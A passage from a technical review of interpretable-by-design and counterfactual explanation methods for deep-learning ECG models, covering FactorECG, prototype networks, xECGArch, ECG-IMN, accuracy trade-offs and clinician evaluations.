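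Rudin disputed the common claim that interpretable models are less accurate, but mainly for data whose inputs already mean something, such as age or blood pressure. A single ECG voltage means nothing by itself, so somebody first has to turn the voltages into features. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz note that models based on hand-made features, such as intervals and amplitudes, are easier to interpret, but that their performance is limited by the quality and completeness of those features. Such models might also miss new signs. For example, a model restricted to the measurements on an ECG printout can't use whatever undescribed pattern helps a network detect a low ejection fraction.

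Several groups have tried to avoid this choice by letting a network learn the features and then restricting how the model uses them.

### FactorECG: a heartbeat in 21 numbers

FactorECG, from University Medical Center Utrecht, reduces a median beat to a short list of numbers and bases its predictions on those. It does this with a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder turns the twelve-lead beat *x* into 32 numbers, called factors, and the decoder tries to redraw the beat from the factors alone. Training needs no diagnoses. In its standard form, it minimises

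$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\beta\sum_{j}\tfrac12\left(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\ln\sigma_j^2\right)$$

where x̂ is the redrawn beat. For each factor *j*, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives a random value from that range. The second term is zero when the mean is 0 and the spread is 1 whatever the ECG looks like, in which case the factor carries no information. Using a factor therefore has a price, which β sets, and the network uses one only if it improves the drawing enough. A high price also encourages factors that vary independently of one another.

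The developers trained the autoencoder on 1,144,331 median beats from 251,473 patients, and found that it needed only 21 of the 32 factors. To see what a factor does, they set all the factors to zero, which gives the average beat, then varied one factor from −5 to 5 and plotted the beats the decoder generated. Factor 10 represents heart rate, with a correlation of 0.96. As it varies, the QT interval changes length and the T wave of the previous beat comes into view, which shows how a single beat can reveal the rate. Hicks and colleagues' network may have used the same features to estimate heart rate from a median beat.

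For ordinary ECG diagnoses, the factors *z* go into a logistic regression,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=b+\sum_j w_j z_j$$

with one set of weights for each of 35 diagnostic statements. Anyone can read the weights and check the sum. Low values of factor 26, for example, go with left bundle branch block. If its weight were −1.2 (an invented figure), a patient with a value of −3 would get +3.6 from this factor.

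ST elevation was one of the factors that most strongly predicted reduced ejection fraction, so the model was partly detecting acute ischaemia, which can weaken the heart. The developers point out that patients with acute ischaemia are found in large hospitals, and that a model relying on this sign may do badly when screening the general population. A heatmap might have highlighted the ST segment, but it would not have shown that the model was responding to its elevation.

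However, the ejection fraction model is less transparent than the diagnostic one. To get the best performance, the developers replaced the logistic regression with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and explained its output with SHAP values. Like heatmaps, SHAP values are a post hoc explanation, but they are much easier to interpret here because they divide the credit among a few dozen factors instead of thousands of voltages.

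The factors don't match physiology one to one. QRS duration correlates best with factor 25, but the correlation is only −0.47, so the factor accounts for 22% of the variation in QRS duration. Factor 30 is the best match for the QT interval, but it is also one of the factors that represent conduction delay and repolarisation. A low value of factor 30 could therefore reflect bundle branch block, a QT interval that is long for another reason, or both. A doctor who saw only that factor 30 had raised the predicted risk would have to look at the tracing to find out which.

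The drawing of a factor, which the decoder produces, also doesn't explain the factor's value for a patient. That value comes from the encoder, an ordinary deep network, and nobody can inspect how it calculates it. Comparing the redrawn beat with the original gives a partial check. The average correlation between the two was 0.90, but it was only 0.62 to 0.70 for ventricular tachycardia and for ST elevation suggesting an infarction, where a doctor may have to act quickly. In those recordings, the redrawn beat accounts for less than half of the variation in the original. A display of the factors should therefore include both beats, so that the doctor can see what the factors have left out.

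### Prototype networks: "this ECG looks like that one"

A prototype network bases its diagnosis on how closely an ECG resembles learned examples. Ming, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, applied this idea to several kinds of sequence, including single heartbeats. Their network converts a beat into a vector *e*, compares it with a set of prototype vectors *p*, and adds up the similarities:

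$$a_i=\exp\left(-\lVert e-p_i\rVert^2\right),\qquad z_c=\sum_i w_{c,i}\,a_i$$

The similarity *a* is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows. The score for class *c* is a weighted sum of the similarities, with no negative weights. If a beat has a similarity of 0.8 to one prototype premature ventricular beat with a weight of 3, and 0.1 to another with a weight of 2, the two prototypes contribute 2.4 and 0.2 to the score for that class.

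Every few rounds of training, the software replaces each prototype with the vector of the most similar real example, so each prototype corresponds to an ECG that a reader can look at. Ming and colleagues trained the network on about 87,000 heartbeats in five classes and got 23 prototypes, which two cardiologists confirmed were meaningful. In their tests on proteins and restaurant reviews, accuracy rose with the number of prototypes and then levelled off. Because more prototypes also give the reader more to compare, Ming and colleagues suggest starting with a few and adding more until the gain in accuracy becomes small.

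*ProtoECGNet* (Sethi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to full twelve-lead recordings and all 71 labels in the PTB-XL database. Two physicians sorted the labels by how a person would read them: 16 concern rhythm, 52 concern the shape of the waves, and 3, such as electrolyte disturbances, require the whole recording. Each group has its own network and prototypes. A rhythm prototype covers all ten seconds of a recording, while a wave-shape prototype covers about 0.94 seconds.

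ProtoECGNet measures similarity by the angle between two vectors,

$$S(z,p)=a\,\frac{z\cdot p}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

where *a* is now a fixed scaling factor. The wave-shape network slides each prototype along the recording and averages the five best matches. Training pulls every ECG towards a prototype for one of its own diagnoses and pushes it away from prototypes for diagnoses it doesn't have. Another term separates the prototypes of diagnoses that rarely occur together, but lets those of common companions stay close.

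The two physicians who reviewed the final prototypes rated them as clear and representative. Their ratings show that a prototype for left bundle branch block is a good example of the condition, but not why the network matched a patient's ECG to it. The network may have matched the two recordings because both have a wide QRS complex, or because both came from older women or from machines with the same filter. The similarity score doesn't separate these reasons.

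The displayed segment can also leave out part of the ECG that the network compared. The wave-shape network is an 18-layer residual network. If it keeps that design's standard filter widths, a prototype shown as 0.94 seconds of ECG can depend on up to 499 samples, or about five seconds. The samples nearest the segment usually affect the match most, but the surrounding rhythm, which the reader would not see, could also affect it.

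A simple test would help with both problems. If the reader thinks two ECGs match because of their wide QRS complexes, a researcher can narrow the complex in one and see whether the similarity falls. Changing the filter or the neighbouring beats would show whether those matter too.

Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoSSL*, developed a method for learning prototypes before anyone has chosen the diagnoses. It trains a network to give similar prototype scores to different ECGs from the same patient, and so learns a bank of 1,000 prototype vectors without labels. To assign prototypes to a new set of diagnoses, the software calculates how well each one separates patients with a diagnosis from patients without it:

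$$q=\frac{\bar a^{+}-\bar a^{-}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(v^{+}+v^{-}\right)}}$$

Here ā⁺ and ā⁻ are the average similarities in the two groups, and v⁺ and v⁻ are the variances. The software then finds the assignment with the highest total, replaces each prototype with a real ECG that has the diagnosis, and fits a logistic regression to the similarities. The method needs few labels, and it outperformed prototype networks trained in the usual way when only 256 labelled ECGs were available.

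But this way of training makes hidden similarities more likely. Two recordings of one patient share a body build, a sex and roughly an age, as well as any heart disease, so the network may learn to count all of these as similarity. The number of prototypes is also a problem. With 14 for each of PTB-XL's 71 labels, the logistic regression for each diagnosis adds up 994 similarities. Song and colleagues report that it relies mainly on positive links to the relevant prototypes, but a doctor who sees one matching ECG still sees only one of those 994 terms.

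### xECGArch: separating wave shape from rhythm

Goettling, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *xECGArch*, use two convolutional networks to detect atrial fibrillation and limit how much of the recording one of them can combine. A unit's receptive field is the stretch of ECG that can affect its output. For a network with *L* layers, its length in samples is

$$r=1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

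where *k* is the width of a layer's filters and *s* is the number of positions they move at each step. Goettling and colleagues chose 300 samples (0.6 seconds) for the short-term network and 5,000 (the full ten seconds) for the long-term one. Each network averages the outputs of its last layer over the recording before classifying it. The final result is a weighted average of the two networks' probabilities, in which the long-term network counts 1.27 times as much.

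This design is meant to make the short-term network analyze the shape of the waves and the other network analyze the rhythm. *Cross-domain transfer learning strategy enhances interpretability of deep learning model explanations* presents this kind of design as an alternative to concept-based explanations, which require someone to define the concepts beforehand. The reader can be certain that no unit of the short-term network can compare beats that are several seconds apart.

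The separation is incomplete. Goettling and colleagues chose 0.6 seconds because a window of that length contains at most one beat at 100 beats per minute, but in atrial fibrillation the ventricles often beat faster, so two R peaks can fall inside the same window. A unit that responds to QRS complexes also indicates the average heart rate once the network averages its output over ten seconds. The long-term network could also use P waves.

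Goettling and colleagues used lead II from 9,854 recordings, half of them with atrial fibrillation, in four public databases. Based on the published rates, the long-term network classified 937 of the 986 test ECGs correctly, and the two networks combined classified 940 correctly. The researchers take the improvement as a sign that the networks use different information. That may well be true, but a difference of three ECGs is too small to show it.

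The researchers still used heatmaps to find out which waves each network used. They compared 13 attribution methods by altering the top-ranked points and measuring how much the networks' error grew. When they replaced the points by interpolation, deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, came first for the short-term network and second for the long-term one. When they set the points to zero, gradient × input came first for both, and deep Taylor decomposition did no better than a random ranking. Goettling and colleagues prefer interpolation because interpolating randomly chosen points hardly affected the networks until about 70% of the recording had been replaced. Their argument is reasonable, but the choice of heatmap still depends on the choice of test, as it does for any other network.

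The chosen maps highlighted P waves and fibrillatory waves for the short-term network and R peaks for the long-term one, as the design would suggest. Goettling and colleagues call an explanation trustworthy when it matches clinical knowledge, but that defines plausibility. The restriction they built in allows a direct check, because evening out the gaps between beats should change the long-term network's output much more than the short-term network's.

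### ECG-IMN: a new linear model for every ECG

A linear model is easy to inspect, but one set of weights can't suit every ECG, because the waves fall at different times in different recordings. *ECG-IMN* describes a deep network that avoids this problem by producing a new set of weights for each recording. Its score is

$$z=\sum_{\ell=1}^{12}\sum_{t}W_\ell(t)\,x_\ell(t)+b$$

where the network calculates both the weights *W* and the bias *b* from the ECG *x*. At 100 samples a second, that gives 12,000 weights for a ten-second recording. The contribution of each point is its weight multiplied by its voltage, and the contributions add up, with the bias, to exactly the score that the model uses. The paper therefore calls the explanations faithful by design.

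The equation is exact, but it explains less than it seems to. Any score can be written as such a sum, whatever process produced it. For example, a network could calculate a score *s* in some way that nobody understands and then choose the weights

$$W_i=\frac{(s-b)\,x_i}{\sum_j x_j^2}$$

Multiplying each weight by its voltage and adding up the results gives *s* − *b*, as required. Each contribution is proportional to the square of the voltage, so an R peak ten times as tall as a P wave gets a hundred times the credit, even if the network based its score entirely on the P wave. Training is unlikely to produce exactly these weights, but the linear equation allows them.

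The weights also don't show what would happen if the ECG were different. Changing one voltage changes the input to the deep network, which then produces new weights and a new bias:

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}=W_i+\sum_j x_j\frac{\partial W_j}{\partial x_i}+\frac{\partial b}{\partial x_i}$$

A reader who looks only at *W* sees just the first of these three terms. An ordinary ReLU network already has an exact linear equation for each ECG, with its gradients as the weights and the rest of the score as the bias. Unlike *W*, those weights predict the effect of a small change in voltage, so in this respect gradient × input offers more than ECG-IMN.

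The bias comes from the same deep network as the weights, and it could also affect the diagnosis without showing in the map. In principle, it could account for the whole diagnosis while the weights stayed near zero. Training slightly favours this, because it penalises large weights to keep the map simple but doesn't penalise a large bias. The paper doesn't report how much of the score usually comes from the bias, a figure that would be easy to calculate and should appear beside every map.

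The software sums the contributions in short windows and colours the ECG accordingly, so the doctor still sees a heatmap. With half-second windows, positive contributions from the QRS complex and negative ones from the T wave can cancel, leaving the segment uncoloured. The paper does not compare the maps with regions marked by experts, but leaves this for future work.

An online demonstration is more useful. It lets users remove a lead or a segment and see how the predicted probability changes. This is a form of occlusion and has all the drawbacks of that method, but it reruns the deep network, so it includes the part of the model that the linear equation leaves out.

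### The cost in accuracy

Most of these designs do nearly as well as an unrestricted network in their developers' own comparisons. The table shows the results where the developers give figures for both kinds of network. The ECG-IMN figures are for its single-output version at 100 samples a second.

| Model | Task | Interpretable design | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactorECG | Ordinary ECG diagnoses | AUROC 0.94 | AUROC 0.96 |
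| FactorECG | Reduced ejection fraction | AUROC 0.90 | AUROC 0.91 |
| FactorECG | Death within a year | AUROC 0.76 | AUROC 0.75 |
| Ming and colleagues' prototypes | Five types of heartbeat | Accuracy 97.7% | Accuracy 98.0% |
| ECG-IMN | Infarction or normal | AUROC 0.963 | AUROC 0.970 |
| ECG-IMN | Hypertrophy or normal | AUROC 0.932 | AUROC 0.937 |
| ECG-IMN | Conduction disorder or normal | AUROC 0.970 | AUROC 0.973 |
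| ECG-IMN | ST or T wave changes or normal | AUROC 0.976 | AUROC 0.979 |

Sethi and colleagues also describe ProtoECGNet as competitive with black-box networks. Goettling and colleagues did not train an unrestricted network for comparison, but their long-term network, which can combine information from the whole recording, was only one percentage point more accurate than their short-term one.

Small differences in AUROC can matter. A model with an AUROC of 0.96 ranks a randomly chosen case below a randomly chosen non-case 4% of the time, while a model with an AUROC of 0.94 does so 6% of the time, or 50% more often. However, the confidence intervals for FactorECG and its comparison network overlap, and both did far better than the ECG machine's rule-based software, which had an AUROC of 0.73. A hospital that replaced this software with FactorECG would get more accurate results and a clearer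 explanation of them.

An average can also hide losses in particular diagnoses. FactorECG was worse than the unrestricted network at detecting a thickened left ventricle and low QRS voltage, probably because its decoder doesn't always get the height of the R wave right. In Ming and colleagues' study, adding prototypes hardly changed overall accuracy, but average precision (the share of beats assigned to a class that really belonged to it) was 85% with prototypes and 90% without them. The prototype network did find more of the beats in each class, 93% against 89%.

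The ECG-IMN comparison is the least like clinical practice. The developers kept only recordings labelled either normal or with the disease in question, and left out those with both labels or neither. A doctor also needs to distinguish an infarction from other diseases, and the loss of accuracy might be larger in that task. Even in this comparison, the gap for infarction widened to 1.7 points of AUROC at 500 samples a second.

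FactorECG's results are also relevant to the worry about losing new signs. Its AUROC for ejection fraction was only 0.01 lower than the unrestricted network's, so most of the information a network needs for this task seems to be in changes that a decoder can draw and a person can see. Cardiologists may be unable to read ejection fraction from a tracing because the evidence is spread over many small, visible changes.

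This may not apply to every disease. An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the beat, and leaving out a sign that changes the voltage by a hundredth of a millivolt in one patient in a thousand adds almost nothing to the reconstruction error. Training would probably discard that sign, even if it were the best evidence of the disease. An unrestricted network trained on the diagnosis could reduce its error by using it.

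### Ratings of explanations

Arends and colleagues, who work at the hospital where FactorECG originated, suggest that interpretable-by-design models may support clinicians better than attribution maps do, but their study tested only the maps. Published evaluations of interpretable-by-design models with human participants mostly measure whether the participants think the explanations look good.

Song and colleagues ran the most careful of these studies. Seven final-year medical students looked at 20 ECGs, each with one of four diagnoses, without knowing which model had produced each explanation. They judged whether each prototype was a good example of the diagnosis and whether it convincingly matched the patient's ECG. The table compares the label-free method with a prototype network trained directly on PTB-XL.

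| | Label-free prototypes | Prototypes trained on diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Good example of the diagnosis | 91% | 66% |
| Convincing match with the patient's ECG | 83% | 68% |
| AUROC on PTB-XL | 0.881 | 0.900 |

The p-value for each comparison was 0.0156, the smallest possible for this test with seven people, so all seven preferred the label-free prototypes. But that model was the less accurate of the two, so the examples that help a network most are not always the ones people find most typical. Further training on labelled ECGs raised the label-free model's AUROC to 0.911, but the students did not rate that version.

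Song and colleagues used 20 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly, to separate the quality of the explanations from the accuracy of the predictions. This excluded the cases in which an explanation could prevent a mistake. A prototype network that wrongly diagnoses left bundle branch block will still show a real example of the block, which may look convincing because the network selects examples that resemble the patient's ECG.

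Ming and colleagues used a stricter test, though only with restaurant reviews. They showed people a review and three prototypes and asked which prototype expressed the most similar sentiment. The network's choice matched the most popular answer 62% of the time, excluding reviews for which most people rejected all three prototypes. The same test with ECGs would show whether those the network treats as similar also look similar to cardiologists. An even better test would give clinicians both correct and incorrect predictions, with and without the prototypes, and count how many of the incorrect ones they accept.

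## Counterfactual ECGs: showing what would change the prediction

A counterfactual ECG is the patient's recording, changed as little as possible to make the model give a different output. Unlike a heatmap, it shows how the tracing would have to change. If a model reports atrial fibrillation, and the altered version differs only in having clear P waves, the doctor knows that adding P waves is enough to change the model's answer.

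### Target, distance and realism

Software can produce a counterfactual by searching for the ECG *z* that minimises

$$L\big(f(z),y\big)+\lambda\,d(z,x)+\mu\,R(z)$$

where *x* is the patient's ECG and *y* is the output that the user asks for, such as "normal". *L* measures how far the model's output is from *y*, *d* how far the new ECG is from the patient's, and *R* how unrealistic it is. The numbers λ and μ set how heavily distance and realism count.

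Without *L*, the search would return the patient's own ECG. If *d* were removed instead, the search could return any ECG that the model classifies as normal, including another person's, which would also differ in heart rate, wave heights and other features that vary between people.

Without *R*, the search tends to find adversarial noise, a pattern of tiny changes that alters the output but means nothing to a reader. If the software moves every voltage by a small amount ε in whichever direction helps, the model's score *s* changes by about

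$$\Delta s\approx\varepsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Suppose a recording has 60,000 voltages, the average gradient is 0.02 per millivolt (an invented figure), and ε is 0.005 millivolts. The score then rises by 6, enough to take a probability from 5% to 95%. On ECG paper, each voltage would move by a twentieth of a millimetre. Larger changes can be unrealistic too. A search might remove the T wave and keep the QRS complex, as if the ventricles had depolarised and never recovered. It might also change lead III without changing lead I or II.

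The measure of distance also affects the result. Suppose *d* is the sum of the squared differences in voltage. If a P wave is deleted, *d* equals the sum of the wave's squared voltages. If the wave is instead moved earlier by its full width, *d* is twice as large, because the tracing changes both where the wave was and where it is now. A search using this measure therefore favours deleting waves over moving them, which is a drawback if the model relies on the PR interval.

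### Searching with a generator

Searching only among ECGs that a generator can produce is one way to keep the result realistic. A generator, like FactorECG's decoder, turns a list of numbers (the latent vector *w*) into an ECG, *G*(*w*). *Generative counterfactual framework for explainable artificial intelligence-ECG predictions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes GCX, a method that uses StyleGAN2, a generator design from image synthesis.

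Jang, Song and Jo (2025), in *CoFE*, set out the steps for a software tool from an overlapping group of researchers. They trained the generator on 300,000 twelve-lead ECGs from MIMIC-IV, an American hospital database. A second network learned to tell real ECGs from generated ones, while the generator learned to produce ECGs that this network classified as real. Jang and colleagues then trained an encoder to find the latent vector whose ECG best matches a given recording. To explain a prediction, the software encodes the patient's ECG as *w*₀ and repeats the step

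$$w_{n+1}=w_n-\eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial w}L\big(f(G(w_n)),y\big)$$

where η is the step size. After *N* steps, *G*(w_N) is the counterfactual. If a company doesn't release its model's gradients, the software could instead change *w* a little at a time, query the model after each change, and keep the changes that bring the output closer to the target.

The formula contains no distance term. The counterfactual stays near the patient's ECG only because the search starts close to it and stops after a set number of steps. The starting point, moreover, is the generator's redrawing of the ECG and not the ECG itself, so the difference that a doctor sees has two parts:

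$$G(w_N)-x=\big[G(w_N)-G(w_0)\big]+\big[G(w_0)-x\big]$$

The left-hand bracket is the change made by the search for a different prediction. The right-hand bracket is the error from redrawing the ECG, which has nothing to do with why the model made its prediction. CoFE overlays the counterfactual on the original ECG, so the two appear together. Overlaying it on the redrawn ECG would show only the change made by the search.

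Jang and colleagues tested the tool on 1,000 ECGs from MIMIC-IV, using one model for atrial fibrillation and another that estimates blood potassium levels. They used the tool to generate counterfactuals intended to make the models' predictions more severe. The table gives the average measurements. The RR interval is the time between successive R peaks.

| Model | Measurement | Original ECGs | Counterfactual ECGs |
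|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | P wave height | 0.09 mV | 0.04 mV |
| Atrial fibrillation | RR interval variability | 46 ms | 85 ms |
| Potassium | T wave height | 0.18 mV | 0.58 mV |
| Potassium | QRS duration | 96 ms | 122 ms |

All four changes match what cardiologists expect, since high potassium makes the T wave taller and the QRS complex wider. They are also measured in millivolts and milliseconds, which a heatmap can't provide. But a T wave three times its original height exaggerates the patient's ECG rather than showing the smallest change that would matter. The p-values, all below 0.05, add little because with 1,000 pairs of ECGs, a paired test reaches that level when the average change is only about 6% of the standard deviation of the changes.

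Lee and colleagues, who used both PTB-XL and MIMIC-IV, also asked for changes in the opposite direction. Their counterfactuals for low potassium had lower T waves, taller P waves, ST depression and prominent U waves (small waves that follow the T wave), all of which fit its known effects. They then tested GCX on six models that only measure a feature, such as the height of the P wave or the variability of the RR intervals. Asking for a higher output produced taller waves or longer, more variable intervals, and asking for a lower output had the opposite effect.

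This is good evidence that the search follows the model, at least when the model measures one obvious feature. A stricter test would check what else changed. If the counterfactuals for a taller P wave also had a faster heart rate, the extra change would most likely come from the generator.

### Does the change come from the model or the generator?

In their ExECG toolkit, Jang and Jo used the same kind of generator to explain an atrial fibrillation (AF) model. For one ECG, the counterfactual raised the predicted probability of AF from 0.0005 to 0.7712. The P waves shrank and the RR intervals became irregular, as expected in AF. But the waveform's shape also became irregular, which increased peak-to-peak variability in a way that Jang and Jo call "not directly attributable to AF".

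A little calculus shows how a generator can add such changes. Let the matrix *J* record how much each voltage of the generated ECG changes when each number in the latent vector changes. One step of the search then alters the ECG by about

$$\Delta x\approx-\eta\,J J^{\mathsf T}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}$$

Without *JJ*ᵀ, this would be an ordinary gradient step, the kind that produces adversarial noise. The matrix replaces the noise with changes that the generator can produce, but it also adds any other changes that the generator has learned to produce with them. In hospital recordings, missing P waves and an irregular rhythm usually occur together. Reducing the P waves through the latent vector may therefore also make the rhythm irregular, even if the model responds only to P waves.

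The CoFE results show that shrinking the P waves and making the rhythm irregular together change the model's output. Jang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned both signs, but it may have learned only one. A researcher could test this by making each change separately, without the generator. If shrinking the P waves raised the predicted probability and making the rhythm irregular did not, the model would be using P waves alone.

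The odd wave shapes in Jang and Jo's example should be tested in the same way. The model may have learned to associate them with atrial fibrillation, perhaps because recordings from patients with the condition were noisier. Or the search may have reached latent vectors for which the generator produces poor ECGs. Restoring the original wave shapes, while keeping the small P waves and irregular intervals, would help to show which explanation is right. If the probability stayed near 0.77, the model did not need the odd shapes. If it fell to 0.05, the model was relying on them, and the counterfactual would have revealed a fault that cardiologists should know about.

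Jang and Jo's potassium example raises the same question about a more plausible change. The T wave became more peaked, the QRS complex widened and the PR interval lengthened. None of their heatmaps had pointed to the PR interval, and they present this as a clinically meaningful change that heatmaps miss. It may be one, since heatmaps represent intervals badly. But high potassium does lengthen the PR interval, so the generator could have learned to draw long PR intervals with peaked T waves, and the model may ignore the interval altogether. Moving the P wave a little earlier in the original ECG and rerunning the model would show which explanation is right. (Jang and Jo also give two sets of figures for this example. In the text the model's output, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises from 0.005 to 0.5395, and in the caption from 0.33 to 0.60.)

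### Segments from another patient's ECG

*UniCoMTE* (Li, Sencan and colleagues, 2025) uses real recordings instead of a generator. The software first finds a training ECG that resembles the patient's and that the model correctly assigns to the target class. It then searches for the smallest set of segments, each a stretch of time in one lead, that changes the model's prediction when copied from the training ECG into the patient's. It tries random changes and keeps those that improve the result. If that fails, it tests segments one at a time and adds more as needed.

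Li and colleagues applied this method to the Brazilian network that Bender and colleagues had studied with integrated gradients. They took donor segments from a public set of 345,779 ECGs and tested the method on a separate set of 827. For the 149 test ECGs that the network classified as abnormal, copying an average of 2.93 segments was enough to change the prediction to normal.

The UniCoMTE paper contrasts its explanations with SHAP's, which give thousands of scores, and concludes that its own are easier to understand. The comparison isn't quite fair, because each segment in a UniCoMTE explanation contains many voltages. One could add up the SHAP scores within the same segments and show only the top three.

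Li and colleagues also tested whether an explanation applies to more than one patient. They took a normal ECG that the network had misclassified, for example as first-degree heart block, and found the substitutions that corrected the error. They then made the same substitutions in other normal ECGs with the same error. This corrected between 43% and 58% of them, depending on the diagnosis, though the figure for atrial fibrillation comes from only eight ECGs. The network may well make the same mistake for the same reason in many patients, but copying any part of a normal ECG into a borderline one could also make the network more likely to classify it as normal. The study needed a comparison with randomly chosen segments to separate these explanations.

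Seven clinicians rated UniCoMTE's explanations of ECGs that the network had correctly called abnormal. They scored how much each explanation made the diagnostic criteria more apparent, from 1 (misleading) to 5 (very helpful). The average score was 3.69, with the highest for right bundle branch block (4.04) and the lowest for sinus bradycardia, a slow but otherwise normal rhythm (3.11). The acknowledgements thank nine clinicians for taking part, including a co-author of the study.

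For four of the ECGs, more than half the ratings were unfavourable. One counterfactual contained flat or distorted stretches, although Li and colleagues had removed 821 nearly flat recordings from the pool of donors. In another, the borrowed segments removed the signs of left bundle branch block but disturbed the PR interval, so the patient seemed to have a block in the AV node.

The other two concerned sinus bradycardia. The clinicians considered these explanations misleading because the heart rate stayed slow, at about 50 beats per minute in both the original and the counterfactual. But if the network did classify the altered ECGs as normal, as the method requires, these may be the most informative explanations in the study, because they would show that the network's prediction of bradycardia can change while the heart rate stays the same. The clinicians were rating how well the pictures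 illustrated bradycardia, so an explanation that accurately showed this fault in the model would get a low score.

### Adapting a stored prototype

Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues (2025), in *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations*, also use real ECGs, but they choose them in advance so that producing an explanation takes less than a second. Their model sorts PTB-XL recordings into five overlapping classes: normal, infarction, ST or T wave changes, conduction disturbance and hypertrophy. For each class, they group similar ECGs and store the most central one in each group, which gives 27 prototypes in all. SHAP scores are meant to guide this selection, after being converted into rules about which voltages must stay within which range.

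To explain a prediction, the software picks the prototype of the target class that is most similar to the patient's ECG. It stretches or compresses the time between the prototype's R peaks to match the patient's. Then it looks for the smallest mask *m*, a grid of zeros and ones, for which

$$f\big((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p\big)=y$$

where *p* is the prototype and ⊙ means multiplying point by point. Wherever *m* is 1, the prototype's voltage replaces the patient's. The software starts by replacing about 10% of the recording and increases the share until the model's answer changes.

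To choose which points to replace, the software ranks them by the difference between the prototype's voltage and the patient's, and doubles the score around the R peaks. It does not use SHAP for this. A highlighted QRS complex is therefore weak evidence that the model used it, as with many heatmaps.

Mozolewski and colleagues compared three versions on 963 ECGs. Validity is the share of attempts that reach the target class.

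| | Whole prototype | Part of the prototype | Part of the prototype, with R peaks aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| Share of voltages altered | 98% | 80% | 78% |
| Temporal stability (0 to 1) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The two perfect scores provide little information. Mozolewski and colleagues stored only prototype ECGs that the model already classified correctly, so replacing the patient's whole recording with one of them always gives the right class. The partial version can always use a larger share of the prototype if a smaller share isn't enough.

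With the R peaks aligned, validity by target class was 98.9% for infarction, 79.8% for conduction disturbance, 68.1% for normal, 65.0% for ST or T wave changes and 13.2% for hypertrophy. Mozolewski and colleagues attribute the low hypertrophy figure to a shortage of good prototypes, since only 23 hypertrophy ECGs met their criteria. That can't be the whole reason, because the same prototypes produced valid counterfactuals every time before alignment.

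The stretching itself probably causes part of the problem. If a prototype has a heart rate of 75 beats per minute and the patient's is 60, the software stretches each beat from 800 to 1,000 ms. A normal QRS complex of 100 ms becomes 125 ms wide, which is above the threshold for bundle branch block. The distortion would be worse for a class with few prototypes, because the closest one is more likely to have a very different heart rate.

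Even the best version alters 78% of the recording, or about 9,360 of its 12,000 voltages. The figure is 91% for counterfactuals that turn an abnormal ECG into a normal one, which is probably the kind a doctor would ask for most often. UniCoMTE's two or three segments are much easier to take in.

The improvement in temporal stability is also weak evidence that a counterfactual remains valid if the recording shifts slightly in time, although Mozolewski and colleagues interpret it that way. Their formula compares the counterfactual with a shifted copy of itself without running the model, so a completely flat line would get a perfect score.

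Three practitioners with 3 to more than 40 years' experience reading ECGs discussed the displays in interviews. All strongly preferred seeing one counterfactual, with the important regions highlighted, to seeing several at once. They became concerned when a counterfactual for infarction changed chest leads that did not fit any known infarct location, but they said some unexpected highlights drew their attention to subtle features they might have missed. One suggested showing a single beat on general wards, a brief reason in emergency departments, and more detailed alternatives in specialist clinics.

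Another approach alters measured ECG features instead of the waveform. *Interpretable ECG Analysis for Myocardial Infarction Detection through Counterfactuals* (2023) extracts features from twelve-lead ECGs, ranks them, and uses counterfactuals to show which ones would have to differ for the prediction to change. Two cardiologists evaluated the results. These explanations are easy to read because the features have names. However, they apply to models that take those features as input, and a network trained on raw voltages may use different information.

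None of these studies reports a score for realism. Researchers could get one simply by showing cardiologists a mixture of real and counterfactual ECGs and counting how often they can tell which is which. Software could also check whether the limb leads are still consistent with one another, which they usually won't be if the counterfactual method has copied a segment into only one of them.

### What a counterfactual adds, and what it can hide

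Unlike a heatmap, a counterfactual gives the direction and size of a change. Another important advantage is that the software runs the model on the altered ECG, so the change in output is measured rather than inferred from colours. In a valid counterfactual, the changes together are enough to produce the new prediction, but they may not all be necessary. A doctor who sees five changes can't tell which of them mattered unless the software also undoes them one by one.

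An ECG usually has many valid counterfactuals. Suppose a model reports an infarction when the ST elevations in V2 and V3 add up to more than 2 mm, and a patient has 1.5 mm in each. Lowering both by 0.5 mm changes the prediction, and so does lowering either one by 1 mm. A search that minimises squared distance will change both leads, because 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1². A search that minimises the number of altered leads will change only one, and the doctor may conclude that the other lead didn't matter. The clinicians' preference for a single counterfactual is understandable, but a display that shows only one should at least state that other changes would also be enough.

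The altered ECG is also easy to misread as information about the patient. Jang and colleagues describe their counterfactuals as showing the causal side of the model's reasoning. This is fair if it means that altering the ECG changes the model's output, but the counterfactual doesn't show how the patient's heart would behave after treatment. Flattening a T wave with software doesn't lower the patient's potassium, and removing the Q waves doesn't recover the ECG from before an infarction. Mozolewski and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians similarly objected that counterfactuals describe hypothetical patients and may be irrelevant to the real one.

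A good generator can also make a bad model look sensible. Pahde and colleagues' network had learned to recognise an artefact in the first second of lead II. A generator trained on ordinary ECGs probably couldn't draw that artefact, so a search limited to its output would have to change the prediction another way, perhaps by making the QRS complex taller. The counterfactual would then show a textbook sign of hypertrophy and omit the artefact the network mainly relied on. Developers looking for shortcuts should therefore also run a search without a generator, though the result will be harder to read.

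### Comparisons with heatmaps

None of these studies compares counterfactuals with heatmaps on faithfulness or on readers' decisions. Li and colleagues compared UniCoMTE with SHAP and LIME only on the number of features in each explanation, and their clinicians rated no heatmaps. Mozolewski and colleagues showed both kinds of explanation but asked about readability, clinical relevance and ease of use. Jang and Jo displayed the two kinds side by side for one atrial fibrillation ECG and one potassium ECG. Li and colleagues say that counterfactuals have improved clinicians' understanding of models that read medical images, but that, to their knowledge, nobody has shown this for ECGs.

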